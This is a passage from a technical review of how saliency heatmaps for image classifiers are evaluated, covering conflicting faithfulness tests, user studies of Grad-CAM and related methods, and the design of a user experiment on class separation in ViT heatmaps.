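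On ResNet-50, the FunnyBirds scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.59. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline scored highest, ahead of RISE (0.58) and Grad-CAM (0.56). On real photographs, however, Integrated Gradients did better with uniform baselines, so a ranking from simple generated scenes is only a rough guide to performance on photographs. According to Nishankar and colleagues, the FunnyBirds study covers the original type of ViT but none of the newer designs.

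### Reading conflicting results

Conflicts between the tests are common, and many of them have a specific cause that one more experiment can check:

| Conflict | Likely reason | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The map matches the outline, but deleting the region hardly lowers the logit | The model uses something else, or the same evidence occurs elsewhere | Delete the region together with the suspected duplicate |
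| The map does well in highest-first deletion and badly in lowest-first deletion | Scattered pixels damage the picture in either order | Add up the map over patches and delete whole patches |
| The map changes with the weights but does no better than random in deletion | The weights affect the map without making it accurate | Try larger regions and another fill, then reject the method if nothing improves |
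| The map adds up to the logit but disagrees with Shapley values | The method divides the score badly, or the fill distorts the reference | Recompute the Shapley values with another fill |

A map that lies mostly on the background can still describe the model correctly. Suppose a boxer stands on a lawn, and the "boxer" map puts 70% of its attribution on the grass and 30% on the dog. The energy-based pointing game would give it a score of 0.3. But if removing the grass lowers the "boxer" logit from 9 to 4, and removing the dog lowers it only to 7, the map's ranking of the two regions is correct.

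The drop could still come from the hole left by deleting the grass. To check, the evaluator can replace the lawn with pavement from another photograph, keep the dog unchanged, and repeat the test with several dogs and kinds of ground. If the logit again falls to about 4, the classifier relies on grass and the map correctly highlights it. If the logit stays near 9, the deletion itself caused the first drop, and the low outline score correctly indicated a problem with the map.

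## What people can do with the heatmaps

The last tests are with users. Researchers have given people four main tasks with heatmaps, which provide different evidence about class separation and boundary precision:

| Task | Example | Property it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Name the class a map explains | Does this map explain "tiger cat" or "boxer"? | Class separation |
| Predict the model's output | Will the model find a cat in this new photograph? | Neither directly |
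| Spot the model's errors | The model answered "boxer". Is that right? | Neither directly, unless people compare maps for several classes |
| Judge whether a map fits an object | Does this map capture the cat? | Boundary precision |

Most of the results come from convolutional networks and predate 2025, so they may not hold for ViTs. The main exception is a 2026 study of models that match pictures with text.

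### Naming the class a map explains

Selvaraju and colleagues used this task in the Grad-CAM paper, with PASCAL VOC photographs that had exactly two labelled categories. They used convolutional networks to make a map for each category, then showed the maps without the photographs to 43 online workers and asked which of the two categories each map depicted. Guessing would give 50%. Workers were right 44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation and 61% with Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's fine detail by Grad-CAM's coarse class map. Adding the class map helped, but workers still did only 11 points better than guessing. The study didn't test the smooth blobs that Grad-CAM produces on its own, because workers had to recognise the object from the map alone.

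In *Disentangling Hallucinations*, Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026) gave 200 people a harder version of this task. The paper covers CLIP, the similar model SigLIP, and the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its ablation tests use a CLIP model with a ViT-B/16 image encoder, which makes it the closest of these studies to ViT classifiers. Each of the 50 photographs contained at least two objects, and the researchers made maps for two of them and for an absent class. Each participant saw 30 maps, plus one as an attention check, and answered with one of the two objects or "none of them". Guessing would be correct about 33% of the time.

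Half of the maps included a correction for one cause of confusion between classes. CLIP scores a class by comparing the picture's vector with the vector of the class name. If the name vectors for "cat" and "dog" have length 1 and an angle $\theta$ between them, and the map is linear in the name vector, then

$$V_{\text{cat}} = \cos\theta\; V_{\text{dog}} + V_{\text{rest}},$$

where $V$ is the map for each name and $V_{\text{rest}}$ comes from the part of "cat" that has nothing in common with "dog". The average cosine between ImageNet class names was 0.59. For a typical pair, the map for an absent class therefore contains 0.59 times the map for the class that is present. The correction removes the parts that a name vector shares with related concepts before computing the map.

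It raised participants' accuracy, confidence and trust. But the choice of heatmap method accounted for more than twice as much of the variation in accuracy, according to the published test statistics. Participants rated their trust after learning the right answer, so a higher rating may partly reflect having guessed correctly.

A dog raises CLIP's "cat" score because the two name vectors overlap, so a faithful map of that score should highlight some of the dog, although Bilgiç and colleagues call this a hallucination. Their corrected map explains a modified score. The correction did not worsen results in a deletion and insertion test that used the original score. The gap between the insertion and deletion results stayed at 6.6 for LeGrad and rose from 0.6 to 2.6 for a method that uses only the last layer's attention and gradients.

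### Choosing among maps for four classes

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each. In the main task, participants saw a photograph with four maps, each for a different class, but no class names. They picked the map they thought belonged to the correct class and the one they thought belonged to the class the model had predicted. Guessing would give 25% for both questions. These are the results for Grad-CAM on convolutional networks:

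| Photographs | Model's prediction | Found the correct class | Found the predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Right | 71.2% | 69.2% |
| Birds | Wrong | 26.4% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet | Right | 51.2% | 48.0% |
| ImageNet | Wrong | 30.0% | 35.6% |

When the model misclassified a bird, participants still found the map of the model's predicted class about half the time, but they did no better than chance at finding the correct class. Participants could evidently learn something from the maps about which class the model favoured, but almost nothing about whether it was right.

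People also find it hard to compare several maps by eye. BagNet always predicts the class whose map has the highest total, so participants only had to find the reddest of the four maps. They managed this for 50.4% of the birds that BagNet classified correctly.

This task gives less direct evidence about class separation than a task in which participants name the class. Participants didn't have the class names, so they couldn't check whether the "boxer" map highlighted the dog. The maps for four similar bird species could also look alike and still be correct.

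### Predicting the model's output

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a VGG16 network would find a cat in each of seven new photographs and a horse in each of seven others. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar examples along with the network's results. Half of the participants also saw LRP heatmaps of the examples. Nobody saw a heatmap of the new photograph, so the heatmaps couldn't reveal the answer.

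Participants with heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045). Over 14 photographs, that is less than one extra correct answer. The paper breaks the results down by type of outcome for all participants together and, apparently, for those with heatmaps. If that reading is right, the other figures follow:

| What the network did | Photographs | Correct without heatmaps | Correct with heatmaps |
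|---|---|---|---|
| Found the animal | 6 | 79% | 80% |
| Missed the animal | 4 | 30% | 44% |
| Reported an animal that wasn't there | 4 | 45% | 49% |

The benefit came almost entirely in cases where the network was wrong. Participants still judged fewer than half of those cases correctly, because they expected the network to be right 67% of the time overall, when it was right only 43% of the time.

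Müller (2024) found a similar pattern in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a systematic review of 68 user studies. When people had to predict what a model would do, heatmaps usually helped only where the model was wrong. When people had to classify the picture themselves, heatmaps helped less often, and usually only where the model was right. Many studies found no effect or a harmful one, and the choice of heatmap method made surprisingly little difference.

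The heatmaps in Alqaraawi and colleagues' study also changed what people noticed. Features that a heatmap can highlight, such as legs or ears, made up 84% of the features participants named with heatmaps and 55% without. People with heatmaps mentioned background and colour less often. This could be a disadvantage if the network depends on brightness or contrast, which a heatmap can't assign to a particular place.

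Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger test, with about 240 people for each of three image sets. Participants studied five images with the network's answers and a heatmap, then predicted its answers for seven new images without heatmaps. They did this three times. One group saw no heatmaps, and another saw maps of whatever stood out visually in the picture, computed without the network. These are the percentages of correct predictions, averaged over the three rounds:

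| What participants saw | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Map made without the network | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Plain gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

The husky result is the strongest evidence that heatmaps can help. The network had learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass, and Grad-CAM improved people's predictions by 21 points. As with the network that distinguished doctors from nurses, the most useful maps would have scored badly against object masks.

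The leaves came from two plant families that laypeople can't easily tell apart by shape. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad all produced statistically significant gains, while Grad-CAM's gain was smaller and not significant. None of the methods helped with the third set, which contained images of kit foxes and red foxes, half of them misclassified.

Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps fail on the foxes because they show which regions influenced the network but not what it detected there. Someone who sees a highlighted ear can't tell whether the network responded to its width or its pointed tip. Consistent with this, heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. This evidence is only suggestive, because the three image sets and their networks also differ in other ways. If Colin and colleagues are right, even perfectly separated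 maps for two dog breeds might not help people understand how a ViT distinguishes them.

A single heatmap also can't show that one region could substitute for another, as with the cat's two ears. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided ImageNet photographs into 49 patches. For about 80% of photographs, a VGG network kept at least 90% of its original confidence with ten or fewer patches visible, and for some photographs, several different sets of patches met this threshold. They drew these sets as a graph that showed how confidence fell as patches disappeared, and asked 100 people which of two partly covered versions of a photograph the network would score higher. People who saw the graph answered significantly more questions correctly than people who saw an ordinary heatmap.

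### Spotting the model's errors

HIVE included a simpler task in which people saw one prediction with its map and judged whether the prediction was right. With Grad-CAM on ImageNet, they accepted 71% of the correct predictions and 55% of the wrong ones. For birds, the figures were 72% and 67%, so the maps hardly helped them tell correct predictions from wrong ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. But they had no group without maps, so people may tend to believe a classifier with or without a map.

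*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* reports a study in which 320 laypeople judged whether a ResNet-34 network had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence, and most groups also saw an explanation. As a control, one group saw heatmaps from a program that outlines the most prominent object without using the classifier. Another group saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class.

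| Added to the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the regions that best support the class | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Outline made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The network was wrong on two-thirds of the test images, partly because a third of them had been altered to fool it, so someone who always answered "no" would have scored about 67%. With every kind of explanation, people scored only slightly higher than this on ImageNet and lower on dog breeds. The differences among the three heatmaps on ImageNet were not statistically significant.

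Heatmaps look more useful when the results are weighted by how often each kind of unaltered photograph occurs in ImageNet. The network alone, accepting or rejecting its own answers by confidence, was right 80.8% of the time. People with only the label and confidence reached 84.8%, and people with heatmaps reached up to 88.8%. The heatmaps that beat the network alone by roughly 6 to 8 points included the outline made without the classifier, so much of the benefit may come from drawing people's attention to the object rather than from information about the model.

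### Judging whether a map fits an object

In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) studied what people consider a good fit between a saliency map and an object. They made Grad-CAM maps from a ResNet-50 network for objects in ImageNet-S and deliberately chose imperfect ones. Each of the 90 participants judged 60 maps, shown as heatmaps, contour lines or plain masks. For each map, they saw nine versions with different display settings and selected all those that captured the object well.

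People were more forgiving of maps that covered too much than of maps that covered too little. On average, they approved 3.6 of the nine versions when the map extended well beyond the object and 2.4 when it covered only a small part. IoU does not distinguish between these two errors. If a cat covers 40 patches, a map that marks the whole cat and 40 background patches has an IoU of 0.5, and so does a map that marks only half of the cat. If a model recognises cats by one ear, a faithful map would therefore be at a disadvantage with human judges as well as on IoU.

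The way the maps were displayed also affected people's judgements. Raising the IoU by 0.1 added about 0.8 approvals for heatmaps and contour lines but only 0.4 for masks, probably because people can discount the fainter regions when they see degrees of brightness. For maps that covered too much, people preferred settings that hid more of the low values. A researcher who adjusts the colour scale separately for each method could therefore change which method people prefer.

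Other researchers compare heatmaps with people's expectations instead of an object's outline. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) reports a study in which participants marked the parts of artworks they considered relevant to a class, such as "Virgin Mary", and then ranked seven heatmaps, including ones from LeGrad and Grad-CAM. A high rank, like a close match to an outline, doesn't show that a heatmap describes the model.

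### Automatic scores, neat outlines and trust

Localization scores barely predict how well people perform with a heatmap, which suggests that a precise outline does little to make one more useful. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* compared scores and human accuracy on 150 photographs from each dataset. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, accuracy had a correlation of 0.22 with IoU and 0.21 with the Pointing Game. For Grad-CAM on dogs and Extremal Perturbation on either dataset, correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.07. Some photographs had only a few human judgements, which would weaken any correlation, but even 0.22 would account for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy.

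Faithfulness scores don't predict usefulness either. Colin and colleagues found a weak and possibly negative relation between deletion scores and how much a heatmap helped people. They tested only six methods on three image sets, so this isn't good evidence that faithfulness is harmful, but a better deletion score can't replace a user study.

One possible explanation is that neat outlines make people trust a model more without improving their judgement. Some evidence supports the part about trust and judgement. Müller reports that heatmaps often raised people's stated trust without improving the joint performance of people and AI. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* found that people with explanations generally accepted more of the network's answers, and on the altered dog photographs they tended to accept wrong ones too.

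The evidence that neat outlines are responsible is much weaker. In HIVE, people's confidence in a prediction had almost no correlation with how well its map matched the object, by IoU or either version of the Pointing Game. People who saw object outlines made without the classifier rejected more of the network's answers than other groups did. The small positive correlations for Grad-CAM on ImageNet fit the trust explanation better, but the network had classified all 150 photographs correctly, so higher accuracy only means that people accepted more answers. These correlations can't show whether a neat map would also have persuaded people to accept a wrong answer.

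None of these studies varied only the neatness of the outline. A direct test would show some people a patch-level map and others the same map trimmed to the object's edge, for both right and wrong predictions. If the trimmed map led people to accept more predictions, with the same increase for right and wrong ones, it would have raised trust without improving judgement. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether gradient maps gave them enough information and made them trust the classification. Such ratings can't show whether the trust is justified unless they are compared between right and wrong predictions.

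Heatmaps can improve people's judgement in some cases, as in the example of the huskies and wolves. Selvaraju and colleagues also found that people could tell from the heatmaps which of two networks was more accurate when both had given the same correct answer. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favoured the more accurate network, the average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation.

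### A user test of class separation

A small experiment can test whether people can tell a ViT's heatmaps for different classes apart. Photographs with two clearly different objects, such as a tiger cat and a boxer, work best. Participants see a photograph with one map and choose which of the two classes the map explains. Each class should be the target equally often. Each participant should see a photograph only once, because someone who has seen both maps can answer by elimination.

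Every participant belongs to one of four groups:

| Group | What participants see | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No map | The photograph alone | 50% |
| Shuffled maps | A map for the same class from another photograph | About 50% |
| Class-blind maps | Rollout, which is the same for both classes | 50% |
| Real maps | The method under test | Above 50% if people can see the separation |

As in the grid pointing game, if a map doesn't depend on the class, accuracy averages exactly chance, even if most people give the same answer. The shuffled maps test whether people can guess the class from the typical size or texture of its maps, even when the maps don't match the photograph. If people shown shuffled maps score 58%, those shown the real maps have to score higher than that.

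Adding a "neither" option, as in Bilgiç and colleagues' study, would also let a study test maps for absent classes. These maps would need a common colour scale, because rescaling each one separately can make a nearly empty map look bright.

The model should misclassify the main object in half of the photographs, for example by calling the boxer a "bull mastiff". The researchers should report results for these photographs separately, since accuracy in HIVE fell from 71% to 26% on misclassified birds. After naming the class, participants can see the model's prediction and judge whether it is right. A participant who accepts every prediction would score 50%. Comparing the groups would show whether visible class separation helps people catch the model's mistakes.

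In Alqaraawi and colleagues' study, participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. With similar variation, a study comparing two groups of 50 people would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 6 points. The 11-point advantage over guessing in the Grad-CAM study would be easy to detect, but detecting a difference of 2 or 3 points between two good heatmap methods would require several hundred people per group.
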